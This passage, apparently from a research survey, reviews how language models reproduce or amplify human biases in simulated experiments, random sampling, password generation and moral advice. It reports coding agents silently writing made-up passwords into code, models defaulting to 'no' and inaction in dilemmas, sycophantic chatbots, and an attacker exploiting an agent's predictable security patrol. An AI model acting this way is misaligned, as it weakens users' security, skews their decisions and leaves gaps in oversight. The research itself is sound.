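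Exaggeration can also lead a researcher to plan a study that is too small. Suppose the researcher wants to show that people favour 7. If people chose evenly, two of them would both say 7 only 1% of the time, so two 7s would be fairly strong evidence of a preference. Two simulated participants both say 7 in 0.9² = 81% of attempts, which suggests that two people are enough. Two real people would both say 7 in only 0.28² ≈ 8% of attempts, so a study of that size would fail about 92% of the time.

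The simulation gets the most popular number right. That is enough for some purposes, such as when a company only wants to know which of several options people like best. But the number a model picks most often matches people's top choice less well on longer ranges, where the model's most frequent pick may be 42.

The available results suggest that models don't always exaggerate human biases by the same amount, so a single correction wouldn't work. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), a review of research on models as consumers, cites evidence that models are easier to nudge than people and discount future rewards more steeply, but choose more consistently between gambles. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that people were far less consistent when choosing between losses than between gains, while Claude Haiku, Gemini Flash and GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern in one version of the task.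 Researchers would therefore need human data for each task to correct the models' results, and collecting those data removes much of the benefit of a simulation.

### Knowing a bias without having it

A model can predict, when asked, how people will err without showing the same bias in its own answers. The matching game requires only this ability, because a model whose own answers favour no number can still choose 7 by predicting that people will.

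Knowing about a bias is also enough for products in which an order should feel random, such as a shuffled playlist. In a fair shuffle of 50 songs, five each by ten artists, each of the 49 pairs of neighbouring songs has a 4 in 49 chance of being by the same artist, so on average there are four such pairs. Listeners who expect random sequences to alternate, as Falk's volunteers did when they rated strings of symbols, could easily mistake these repeats for a fault. A programmer who knows about the bias can write a short rule that spaces the artists out, so the program doesn't need to have the bias itself.

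A general chatbot would do better to know about human biases than to have them, since the same model may forecast customers' choices in one conversation and give financial advice in the next. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, tested whether models have this knowledge. They took 9,831 pairs of gambles, each already presented to at least 15 people, and asked five models which gamble a participant would choose. For two of the models, the table shows how strongly the predictions correlated with people's choices and with always taking the gamble that pays more on average.

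| Model | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the higher average payout |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, answer only | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with written reasoning | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o, answer only | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, with written reasoning | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People's actual choices | | 0.48 |

When the models reasoned first, they predicted that people would nearly always take the better-paying gamble, which is much more consistent than people are. GPT-4o gave almost the same result when asked to choose as a participant, with a correlation of 0.90. Its predictions for monkeys matched people's choices better than its predictions for people did.

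Reasoning slightly improved GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with people's choices, but its average squared error rose from 0.137 to 0.160. This may be partly because its reasoned answers hardly varied. If 60% of people choose a gamble and the model predicts it every time, the squared error is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. This is another form of exaggeration, and it would remain even if the model always correctly predicted which option most people prefer.

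Liu and colleagues suggest that the models learn what people are like partly from edited text. Writers and editors remove mistakes from books and news articles, so people may look more rational in print than they are. This weakens the second step of the argument from imitation, which assumes that the text contains people's errors. The explanation is untested, and it applies better to poor decisions than to habits such as picking 7, which no editor would correct.

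People make the same assumption about each other. In another experiment, participants saw which set of objects someone had chosen and inferred what that person liked, reasoning as if the choice had been rational. GPT-4o's inferences correlated with theirs at 0.97. The models therefore matched people's expectations of others much better than they matched people's actual behavior. This shared assumption could help an assistant interpret requests the way another person would.

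The evidence on models newer than GPT-4 is mixed. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that reasoning models choose the higher average payout unless the prompt gives other instructions, and show little loss aversion. But the same models were better than models without reasoning at reproducing the direction in which emotions shift people's choices, so they may be able to simulate human error better than their default answers suggest. Bini and Jin (2026) found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers on tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers on tasks about beliefs. Telling models to decide rationally reduced their biases. Prompting a model to be less biased is probably easier than prompting it to show the right amount of human bias, because a model can often calculate the rational answer, while the human answer has to come from data.

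Developers can fine-tune a model on those data without giving the bias to every copy of a chatbot. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur with a version of LoRA, the light tuning method from the dataset-swapping experiment. The tuning added parameters equal to only 0.15% of Llama's own. Removing them restores the original model, so a developer could switch them on to forecast human choices and leave them off for everything else.

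## Where true randomness is needed, and how to get it

Human-like bias does harm in tasks that depend on chance. Some of these tasks need each outcome to come up as often as it should. Others need values that nobody can predict from earlier ones or from the habits of the source. A list that repeats 0 to 9 in order contains each digit equally often, but the next digit is easy to predict.

### What different tasks require

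A lottery for school places needs to give each applicant the right chance of winning. Suppose a chatbot picks the winner from ten applicants numbered 1 to 10, and 90% of its answers are 7. Applicant 7 then has a 90% chance of winning, and each of the others has about 1%. An official who knows about this bias could also give the number 7 to a friend. Shuffling the numbers first would make the lottery fair whichever number the chatbot picked, but the fairness would then come from the shuffle, which would need its own source of randomness.

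Medical trials need random assignment for two reasons. It makes the treatment and control groups similar on average, even in ways nobody has measured. It also prevents doctors from foreseeing the next assignment, which matters because a doctor who expects the next patient to get the placebo might hold back someone who seems to need the treatment. When assigning patients, Llama 3.1 reached an 80% rate of switching groups from one patient to the next. At that rate, a doctor who always predicts a switch is right 80% of the time instead of 50%.

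Programs that learn by trial and error need randomness to explore. Unless they sometimes try options that look worse, they will never find out that an early estimate was wrong. A model that is supposed to try a neglected option in one round out of ten, but names its usual choice every time, learns nothing new. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, a paper from Google DeepMind, suggests that this may be one reason language models explore too little and fail to act on their own correct conclusions. Exact probabilities matter less when a task needs only variety. In the paper's example, evolutionary search, a model keeps proposing changes to a program, and any mixture of proposals will do.

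Against an opponent, predictability is costly, as the rock-paper-scissors results showed. Passwords are the extreme case, because a single correct guess is enough.

### Fifty passwords from one model

Researchers at the security company Irregular sent the prompt "Please generate a password" to several models, 50 times each, in separate conversations (*Vibe Password Generation*, February 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 produced only 30 distinct passwords. One, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, appeared 18 times, and three others appeared twice each.

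Even the distinct passwords were much alike. More than half began with G, and the second character was nearly always 7. No password used the same character twice. If each of 16 characters comes at random from a set of 70, the probability of no repeats is

(70 × 69 × 68 × … × 55) ÷ 70^16 ≈ 0.16,

so about 42 of 50 random passwords would contain a repeat. Irregular suggests that Claude avoids repeats because they look less random, which would be the same error that people and models make with digits.

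It is less clear that the passwords themselves come from people. Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity quoted in ITPro's *Using AI to generate passwords is a terrible idea, experts warn*, attributes their familiar structures to training data. But `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` is nothing like the passwords people usually choose. GitGuardian's *The Bot Fingerprint*, a follow-up study of 40 models by another security company, found that only xAI's models often gave human-like passwords such as `P@ssw0rdS3cur3!2023`. The others seem to reproduce an idea of what a random password looks like. The string `#kL9` appeared in passwords from four companies' models, which suggests a common source, but that source could be human text or other models' output.

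### How strong these passwords are

An attacker who tries Claude's favourite password first would succeed 36% of the time, if the share in the sample is right. Cryptographers measure this worst case with min-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the likeliest password:

min-entropy = −log₂(0.36) ≈ 1.5 bits.

The result of two fair coin flips is harder to guess, at 2 bits. With a sample of only 50, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 50%, or about 2.1 to 1.0 bits.

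The attacker would also have to know the favourite for the set-up the victim used. GitGuardian collected 200 passwords from Claude Opus 4.6, of which only 35% were unique. It reports that they all began with a lower-case letter, so they can't have included Irregular's favourite, which begins with a capital G. The prompt or settings probably differed. An attacker could easily collect samples from several likely set-ups, but the 36% figure applies only to the one that Irregular tested.

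Irregular's own estimates are much higher than 1.5 bits because they use Shannon entropy, which is an average over all possible passwords:

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

A character chosen uniformly at random from 70 has log₂ 70 ≈ 6.13 bits of entropy, so a random password has about 98 bits if it has 16 characters and just over 120 if it has 20. The researchers estimated the entropy of Claude's passwords by counting how often each character appeared at each position in the 50 passwords. The first character had 2.08 bits, and all the positions together had about 27.

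GPT-5.2 has a setting that reveals its five most likely tokens at each step, with their probabilities. In one 20-character password examined this way, the first character had 2.19 bits of entropy, while the fifteenth had almost none because the model gave the digit 2 a probability of 99.7%. The average was about 1 bit per character, or about 20 bits in total.

The estimate for Claude is probably too high. Adding up the positions treats them as independent, but anyone who sees that a password starts with `G7$kL9` can guess much of the rest. The estimate for GPT-5.2 avoids this problem because each probability already depends on the earlier characters. But it is based on a single password, and it counts all the characters outside the top five as one.

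Shannon entropy can also make a password source look safer than it is. Suppose a source gives one password 36% of the time and otherwise picks evenly from 2^40 others, which is about a trillion. Its entropy is

0.36 × 1.47 + 0.64 × (0.64 + 40) ≈ 26.5 bits.

A source that chooses evenly among 2^26.5, or about 95 million, passwords has the same entropy as the uneven source. But an attacker's first guess is right 36% of the time against the uneven source and only about once in 95 million attempts against the even one. Locking an account after a few wrong guesses protects moderately weak passwords, but not one that the attacker guesses on the first try.

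A model's passwords can be predictable even if it never repeats one. The GPT-5 models in GitGuardian's test each gave 200 different passwords, but 52% of GPT-5.2's passwords contained `7!`, about 4,500 times the rate in random passwords. Llama 3.3 put the string `Gx#8dL` in 96% of its passwords.

### Passwords that nobody asked for

A coding agent, a model that writes and runs software, can create a secure password with one command. Irregular found that agents sometimes make one up instead. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually ran the command when the prompt was "Please generate a password", but stopped doing so when "generate" was changed to "suggest". Some agents used a secure method when asked for "a secure MariaDB server" (a type of database), but could make up the password when the request didn't include the word "secure". Developers who don't read the code may never learn that it contains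 a made-up password.

GitGuardian looked for these passwords in public code. It used its 8,000 sample passwords to train Markov chains, which are simple statistical models of how often each character follows the one before. It then scored 34 million passwords that appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026, and classified 28,000 of them (0.08%) as written by language models. The company concluded that the problem was not widespread.

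The true number could be much lower, since falsely flagging one password in 1,200 would produce the whole count. It could also be higher, because GitGuardian counted only high-confidence matches. Of the relevant commits (saved changes to a program), 41 listed Claude as a co-author, so at least some agents leave passwords in code.

An attacker can use the same Markov chains to generate likely passwords, and a common password-cracking program already accepts them. The chains also identified the right model for 55% of new sample passwords, so a leaked password can reveal which model wrote it. *FLIPS* (2026) uses this kind of regularity to identify models from the sequences they write when asked for random ones. It cites earlier research in which people could also be identified by how the random numbers they made up departed from true randomness.

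### Knowing the odds without being able to follow them

*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* argues that not knowing the right probabilities isn't the main reason models fail sampling tests. The researchers asked Qwen3 and Gemini models for digits from 0 to 9, numbers between 0 and 1, and values from a bell curve. In each test, they drew 1,024 samples from separate requests. The models described the distributions correctly in their reasoning, but their answers failed every statistical test. Even for the best result, Gemini 3.0 Pro's on the bell curve, the probability of a correct source matching that poorly was only about 10^−42. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose 3 according to the summary of its reasoning, but answered 8.

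An option's position in a list sometimes seemed to matter more than its meaning. When the options were left, right, up, down and fire, the models favoured "up". When the order was up, down, left, right and fire, they favoured "left" and "right". The third option was popular both times. Turning off reasoning did not help. Qwen3-8B then gave 42 every time it was asked for a number from 1 to 100.

As in earlier comparisons, the base models were much closer to an even distribution. The researchers turned reasoning off and read the probabilities of the ten digits directly from two versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3.

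| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 5.9% | 8.0% | 13.2% | 13.6% | 12.4% | 10.0% | 11.7% | 9.4% | 5.7% |
| Reasoning model | 0.6% | 0.02% | 1.1% | 69.4% | 4.4% | 8.3% | 0.1% | 15.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

The total variation distance from an even spread is 0.11 for the OLMo 3 base model and 0.65 for the reasoning model. The distribution from the base version of Qwen3-8B is also nearly even, at 0.12. Sharpening alone can't explain the change in OLMo 3, because the base model gives 4 a slightly higher probability than 3, while the reasoning model gives 3 about 16 times the probability of 4.

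### A patrol that an attacker can watch

The researchers then tested what harm this failure could cause. A model played a security agent that could inspect one of four servers at a time. They prompted it to select each server with equal probability, so that an attacker could not exploit its habits. The attacker knew how often the agent inspected each server and chose one to attack. The attack failed only if the agent was inspecting that server.

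If the agent inspects server i with probability pᵢ, an attack on that server succeeds with probability 1 − pᵢ. The attacker does best by choosing the server with the smallest probability:

attacker's success = 1 − min pᵢ.

The four probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest can't be more than one quarter. The attacker therefore succeeds at least 75% of the time, and the agent can keep the rate at 75% only by inspecting all four servers equally often.

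| Agent | Attacker's success | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 75.0% | 1 in 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6% | about 1 in 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.9% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99.9% | about 1 in 1,000 |

These rates come from 1,024 separate requests per model, so a probability of 0.001 means the model chose the server it picked least often about once. The two agents at 99.9% almost never guarded one of the servers.

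All of the loss comes from the attacker's knowledge of the patrol. An attacker who picks a server at random succeeds 75% of the time against any agent, because the four values of 1 − pᵢ always average 0.75. A test with a random attacker would therefore show nothing wrong with the Gemini agents. A real attacker would have to watch the patrol for a while, but would easily notice a server that goes uninspected for 50 rounds.

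### Running a random number generator

The proposed remedies get their randomness from different places, which largely determines whether they are safe for passwords.

| Remedy | Source of the randomness | Safe for passwords? |
|---|---|---|
| Run a random number generator | A program outside the model | Yes, if the generator is cryptographic |
| Convert a supplied seed | Whoever supplies the seed | Only if the seed is secret and hard to guess |
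| Build a seed from the model's own text | The draws that pick the tokens | No |
| Ask for many values at once | The draws that pick the tokens | No |
| Change the training | The draws that pick the tokens | Not established |

A language model can get random numbers by running a generator, but this can fail in ways that are easy to miss. The Google DeepMind researchers let Gemini models write and run Python code, and the models correctly used Python's function for random whole numbers. Separate runs still kept producing the same few values. The researchers suspect that the environment started each run from the same seed, the number from which a generator calculates all its output.

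The problem went away when the model followed an instruction in the prompt to take a new seed from the clock. Gemini 3.0 Pro did this reliably, but Gemini 2.5 sometimes didn't. Requests sent at nearly the same moment could still produce certain numbers too often. The researchers recommend a generator that keeps running between requests, so that each request gets the next value in a single sequence.

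A clock seed is good enough for a simulation but not for a password. A day has 86.4 billion microseconds, so an attacker who knows the date has at most that many seeds to try, or about 36 bits. Python's standard generator also isn't designed to resist attack, and someone who sees enough of its output can calculate the rest. A cryptographic generator starts from a secret seed that is too long to guess, and seeing its earlier output is of no practical use in predicting what comes next. Irregular recommends such generators, including the `openssl rand` command.

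Whether an agent runs a secure password generator can depend on a single word in the prompt. Irregular therefore advises companies to rely first on technical controls that block or replace passwords written by agents, and only second on written instructions to the agent. GitGuardian adds that a password in a chatbot's answer has already passed through the provider's systems and may stay in a log. The safest arrangement is probably for a program to generate and store the password without the model receiving it.

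### Converting a seed from outside

A model can also turn a random number in its prompt into a choice. In one example from the DeepMind paper, the prompt gives Qwen3-32B the number 0.6394… and seven colours. The model multiplies the number by 7 to get 4.48, rounds down to 4, and picks purple, which is number 4 counting from 0.

Models do this well because it is ordinary arithmetic. Qwen3 models with 4 billion or more parameters passed the test for ten equally likely digits, and those with 8 billion or more also passed the harder test for a bell curve. Direct sampling therefore fails mostly because models have trouble producing randomness, rather than using it.

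The researchers also gave models a random number generator's code and a seed, and had them work out the output without running the code. Qwen3-8B got the right digit 97.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94.3%, but they failed on generators that multiply very large numbers. When the models had to choose the seed, they favoured certain seeds, so the output was again not truly random.

The result is only as unpredictable as the supplied number. Python's generator returns the number in the colour example when its seed is 42, so anyone who guessed the seed could predict the answer. A secret number from a cryptographic generator would avoid this, but anyone with such a generator can make a password without a language model. Supplied numbers are more useful for choices that a simple program can't make, such as which of several plots a story should follow.

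### Building a seed from the model's own text

*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) proposes a method that needs no outside source of randomness. The prompt tells the model to write a random string and then calculate its choice from that string. The model usually adds up the characters' numerical codes, divides by the number of options and takes the remainder. For a coin flip, the string `K7m` has codes 75, 55 and 109, which add up to 239. Dividing by 2 leaves a remainder of 1, which could stand for tails.

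The sum can be nearly even-handed although the characters are not. Suppose each character's code is odd with probability q, independently of the others. The probability that the sum of n codes is odd is

P(odd) = (1 − (1 − 2q)^n) ÷ 2.

If one character gives an odd number 80% of the time, the sum of two characters is odd 32% of the time. The figure is 43.5% for four characters, 49.2% for eight and 49.99% for sixteen. Each extra character removes much of the remaining bias. Misaki and Akiba prove a similar result for more than two options.

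They tested the method on five models, comparing 100 answers at a time with the probabilities in the prompt. The table shows the mismatch as Jensen–Shannon divergence multiplied by 1,000. Even a true random source doesn't score 0, because 100 draws rarely match the probabilities exactly.

| Task | GPT-4o, direct | GPT-4o, with string | DeepSeek-R1, direct | DeepSeek-R1, with string | Random number generator |
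|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 15.6 | 4.4 | 36.1 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Coin with 70% tails | 117.3 | 9.6 | 69.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Three options (10%, 20%, 70%) | 113.1 | 9.8 | 49.5 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Nine options, one with 36% | 290.3 | 34.2 | 138.2 | 18.1 | 13.7 |

GPT-4o scored 117.3, exactly what a model scores if it says tails every time, so it ignored the 30% chance of heads. With the string, DeepSeek-R1 scored close to the random number generator. In rock-paper-scissors, the method also let it roughly break even against strong programs that look for patterns.

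The formula assumes that characters are independent, but models tend to repeat the same strings. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3.5-27B often began its "random" strings with `K7mP9xQ2`. A fixed calculation always turns the same string into the same choice, so it can even out the randomness in the strings but can't add any. If a model wrote one string 36% of the time, as Claude did with one password, some option would come up at least 36% of the time, however many options there were.

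Misaki and Akiba warn that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters may get the arithmetic wrong, and that some models use only the first character as a shortcut.

### Comparing two strings

Guo and colleagues try to cancel a model's preferences by having it write two strings of 16 characters. The model shuffles each string, then compares them position by position. It writes 1 if the first string's character has the higher character code and 0 otherwise. With the short strings `K7m` and `b4T`, the codes are 75 against 98, 55 against 52 and 109 against 84, so the model writes 011. In binary, 011 is 3, and dividing by 2³ gives 0.375. The model then converts that number into a choice, as it would with a supplied seed.

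If both characters come independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to have the higher code, however uneven the distribution is. Only ties upset the balance, because they always count as 0:

P(1) = (1 − P(tie)) ÷ 2.

If 10% of comparisons are ties, 1 comes up 45% of the time. This matters because the models choose characters very unevenly. When Guo and colleagues asked for random strings, Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 available characters.

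In tests on five models and five continuous distributions, with 200 draws at a time, the method came closer to the target than both direct prompting and the single string in 24 of 25 cases. The measure was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the draws and the target. For numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, Claude Opus 4.6's gap fell from 0.717 with direct prompting to 0.241 with one string and 0.141 with two. A perfect source would average about 0.06. In 13 of the 25 cases, the method's average gap was still above 0.096, the usual limit for what chance could explain.

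The weak point is probably that the two strings aren't independent, since the model writes the second with the first already in its input and also does the shuffling. When Guo and colleagues replaced the model's strings with strings from a program, the errors shrank further, so the model's strings had caused most of the remaining error.

The method worked well on the multiple-choice task described earlier, which Guo and colleagues gave to Qwen3.5-9B. Direct prompting put 63.9% of the correct answers at C and 3.3% at A. Using one string reduced C's share to 37.6%, and using two brought every position to between 24% and 27%.

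The result is still not safe for a password, because an attacker can run the same model with the same prompt and collect the strings it tends to write. Guo and colleagues warn against using their method for cryptographic keys, security tokens or anything with direct financial stakes. Exam answers only need to come up equally often, because students don't study the model that wrote the exam. The method also uses far more computing than a random number generator, since the model has to write two strings and all the arithmetic for every value.

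### Asking for many values at once

A model can even out its counts when it has its previous answers as input, as the earlier comparison of lists and single requests showed. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* tested several ways of supplying those answers. When Gemini 2.5 Pro received its full history before each new digit, it produced each digit about equally often but tended to jump away from recent values. When it received only the last digit, it mostly alternated between 7 and either 1 or 2. These errors resemble over-alternation in coin flips. Some long lists repeated a pattern every ten values.

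Longer lists are not necessarily better. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* describes how a model can correct an early imbalance as its list grows, while small errors in its own output build up and distort later values. The paper reports that the errors outweigh the corrections as lists get longer.

A list is therefore suitable when only the totals matter, as with the answer positions in a single exam. It is unsuitable when someone can see part of the list and gain from predicting the rest, as in a medical trial or a series of inspections.

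### Changing the training

Developers could also try to train models to sample correctly. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* mentions two attempts. One fine-tunes a model to match a target distribution, and the other uses a form of reinforcement learning that favours varied answers. According to the paper, it is unclear whether either could be part of general post-training without losing its effect or weakening the model's other abilities.

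The software that picks each token already draws at random, so training only has to make the model's probabilities right. The base models in the digit test were already close. Getting them right in general is hard because the right probabilities depend on the request. A model would have to spread them evenly over ten digits, put 70% on one side of a biased coin, and produce the right probabilities for ranges and options that weren't in its training data. For a password, the probabilities would have to be nearly even at every character, and the software would also need a cryptographic random number generator.

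## Errors of judgement in advice and decisions

Someone deciding whether to have an operation needs sound judgement from an adviser, but an adviser with the same bias will tend to repeat the person's mistake instead of correcting it.

Two opinions usually beat one because their errors partly cancel, but a shared error doesn't cancel. Suppose that a person and a model both estimate a cost after seeing the same irrelevant high number. Each estimate is too high by b on average, and each also has an independent random error with a standard deviation of σ. If we average n such estimates, the typical (root-mean-square) error is

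√(b² + σ²/n).

With b = 10 and σ = 20, one estimate has a typical error of 22.4 and the average of two has 17.3. If the second adviser tended to guess 10 too low instead, the average would have a typical error of 14.1. The average of a thousand advisers who share the bias would still be off by about 10.

When a thousand managers make their own forecasts, their individual errors mostly cancel in the total. If they all ask the same model, its errors enter every forecast and don't cancel, whether or not the model learned them from human text.

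### Advice to do nothing

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting. In a medical example from *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), an adviser with this bias might recommend letting a scheduled operation go ahead, but advise against scheduling it for the same patient if nobody had already done so.

In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 people from a representative US sample. The people and models answered 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule.

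Language models can favour inaction much more strongly than people do. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant changing nothing, such as staying in a hated job that helps many people. The models therefore looked more altruistic than people, but on these figures the whole difference comes from cases where altruism required no action.

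The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. Cheung and her colleagues adapted everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum and asked both whether to do something and whether not to do it. The gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 in the four models. Omission bias looks like an amplified human error, but the general preference for "no" has no clear counterpart in people.

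Post-training may have produced the omission and yes–no biases. Among the versions of Llama 3.1 tested, the chat version showed both strongly, while the base model and Centaur did not. The base model may have been answering almost at random, but that is less likely for Centaur, which had learned to predict people's choices in psychology experiments.

Lee and colleagues built a larger test, with 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is there. One question asks whether to tell the friend to go ahead. The other asks whether to stop the friend, who is about to do it. Answering "no" to both favours inaction, although the deer suffers in one case and dies quickly in the other. Answering "yes" to both is the opposite error, action bias. The table shows five of the eight models tested.

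| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

A program that answered at random would favour the same outcome half the time, and the two smallest models in the table did so less often than that. Gemini had the least omission bias but contradicted itself more often than the larger Llama, because it often answered "yes" both times.

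These rates are higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas. Lee and colleagues started with 657 pairs and kept those on which a model gave conflicting answers when playing followers of different moral philosophies. The average rate of omission bias was about 30% on the pairs they kept and 17% on a random sample of the full set.

A person could also answer "no" both times on principle, believing they should neither order the deer's death nor overrule a friend who knows what to do. Lee and colleagues don't claim that acting is morally better than not acting. Their score shows that a model's advice depends on what would happen by default. This dependence is a more serious problem in some decisions than in others.

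### Preferring a word or preferring a verdict

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) examined the tendency to answer "no" in ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, using 20 moral dilemmas. A model might answer "no" too often because of a bias toward the word itself, toward its position after "yes" in the prompt, or toward rejecting something. Huang separated these by reversing the question, the order of the options and the labels. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a score near −1 means the model answers "no" both when asked if it approves of a course of action and when asked if it opposes it.

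Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 with reasoning off. The verdict word accounted for −0.70 of this and its position for −0.21. When the options had the neutral labels A and B, the model had almost no preference for either verdict. Its apparent bias against approving therefore came mostly from the answer format.

GPT-5.6 Luna showed the reverse pattern. It scored only −0.08 on the ordinary test, but with neutral labels it had a preference of 0.42 for the affirmative verdict, which was "approve" when it was asked whether it approves and "oppose" when it was asked whether it opposes. A check that only reversed the yes/no question would have missed this preference. The newest models were not consistently less biased than older ones.

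Asking a model to state its decision in its own words avoids much of the problem. In Huang's test, 97.5% of 23,035 such answers clearly committed to one course. They also agreed well with the models' positions on rating scales (median correlation 0.87). But Huang never changed which course in a story required action, so the test doesn't show whether free text removes omission bias.

### What biased advice does to people

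Maier told Dolan that the moral-advice study hadn't tested whether such advice sways anyone. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot tested how biased systems affect people's own judgements, though not with language models.

Researchers showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53.1% of the time. An image classifier trained on those answers labelled sets as sad 65.3% of the time. The classifier could learn the task, since it was 96% accurate when trained on correct answers.

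Noise in the training data seems to explain the exaggeration. When trained on random labels, 53% of which were "sad", the classifier chose "sad" every time. Always giving the more likely answer is the best way to match such labels, just as the chess program Maia predicts people best by always playing their most likely move.

A new group of people then judged each set, saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. By the last block of trials, they said "sad" 61.4% of the time even before seeing the classifier's answer, up from 49.9% before they started working with it. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no reliable increase.

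The label on the answers also affected the results. When participants saw the classifier's answers but thought a person had given them, the figure in the last block was only 55.3%. People changed their answers in 33% of disagreements with the AI, compared with only 11% of disagreements with another person.

In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went from left to right. They worked with programs whose errors the researchers had set in advance. A program that overestimated by about 25 points raised people's own average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points within 30 trials. An accurate program reduced the average size of people's errors from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The two programs influenced people by similar amounts relative to the variation in each measure, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

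These experiments show that people can absorb a system's bias without copying its current answer, and without noticing how much it has affected them. The findings may apply less to conversations with a chatbot, because participants judging dots and faces had little to go on besides the system's answers, while a chatbot's user can also examine its reasons. Those reasons might expose the error or make it more convincing.

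*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in which flattering chatbots made users less willing to repair conflicts with other people. Users also trusted these chatbots more, so they had less reason to look for a second opinion.

### What a biased user does to the model

A model might also pick up a user's bias and repeat it in its advice. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* tested this on eight models, most of them from 2024, using nine biases from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark. Each model answered the benchmark's questions with no earlier user message, after a neutral message, and after a message expressing one of the nine biases.

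Biased messages raised the average bias score in six of the eight models, but most of the increase came from adding a message of any kind. For the small Llama 3.1, the score was 0.350 with no message, 0.436 after a neutral one and 0.401 after a biased one. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score fell from 0.393 with no message to 0.293 after a neutral one and 0.330 after a biased one.

A user message that showed one bias, such as anchoring, was no more likely to increase that bias in the models than to increase another. Only the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, rose consistently in all eight models, and it rose whichever bias the user had expressed.

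Even the general increase may mean only that the extra messages made the models' answers more scattered, not more biased. The researchers ignored whether scores were positive or negative, so scatter alone could raise them, as with Malberg and colleagues' random program. The results are also compatible with the finding that models follow a hint at a wrong answer, because these messages expressed a way of thinking rather than naming a particular answer, as a hint does.

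### When a simple rule is better

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that heuristics can work better than careful calculation. When data are scarce, a simple rule that ignores some of the evidence can be more accurate than a complex one, because the complex rule fits chance variation as if it were a real pattern.

For example, suppose two shops sell an average of 95 and 105 loaves a week, each with a standard deviation of 20. The owner doesn't know these averages and has to forecast sales from a few weeks of records. The more careful method uses each shop's own average and has an expected squared error of 400/n after n weeks. The simple rule treats the shops as identical and uses their joint average. Each forecast is then off by 5 on average, but it uses twice as much data, so the expected squared error is 25 + 400/(2n).

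| Weeks of records | Each shop's own average | Joint average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 125 |
| 8 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 8 | 29 |

The simple rule ignores a real difference between the shops, yet it forecasts better for the first seven weeks. After that it forecasts worse, and more data cannot remove its error of 5.

Whether a human heuristic suits a model therefore depends on how much information the model has about the case. A model is trained on far more text than any person has read, which favours more complex rules for general questions. But it may have only a few sentences about the user's life, much less information than a friend would have.

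Omission bias can be defended in a similar way. If a patient already has an operation scheduled, a doctor has probably decided that it is needed, so an adviser who knows little else has good reason to leave the schedule alone. Keeping the default becomes an error when the adviser has the full medical record, or when the default came about by accident. A model that learned from text or ratings to keep the default may do so whether or not it has good reason to.

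Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, question whether developers should remove cognitive biases at all, since many help people reach satisfactory decisions, depending on the context. They add that correcting a bias requires a choice of values. For example, neither option is neutral when a self-driving car must either stay on course and hit three pedestrians or turn and hit one.

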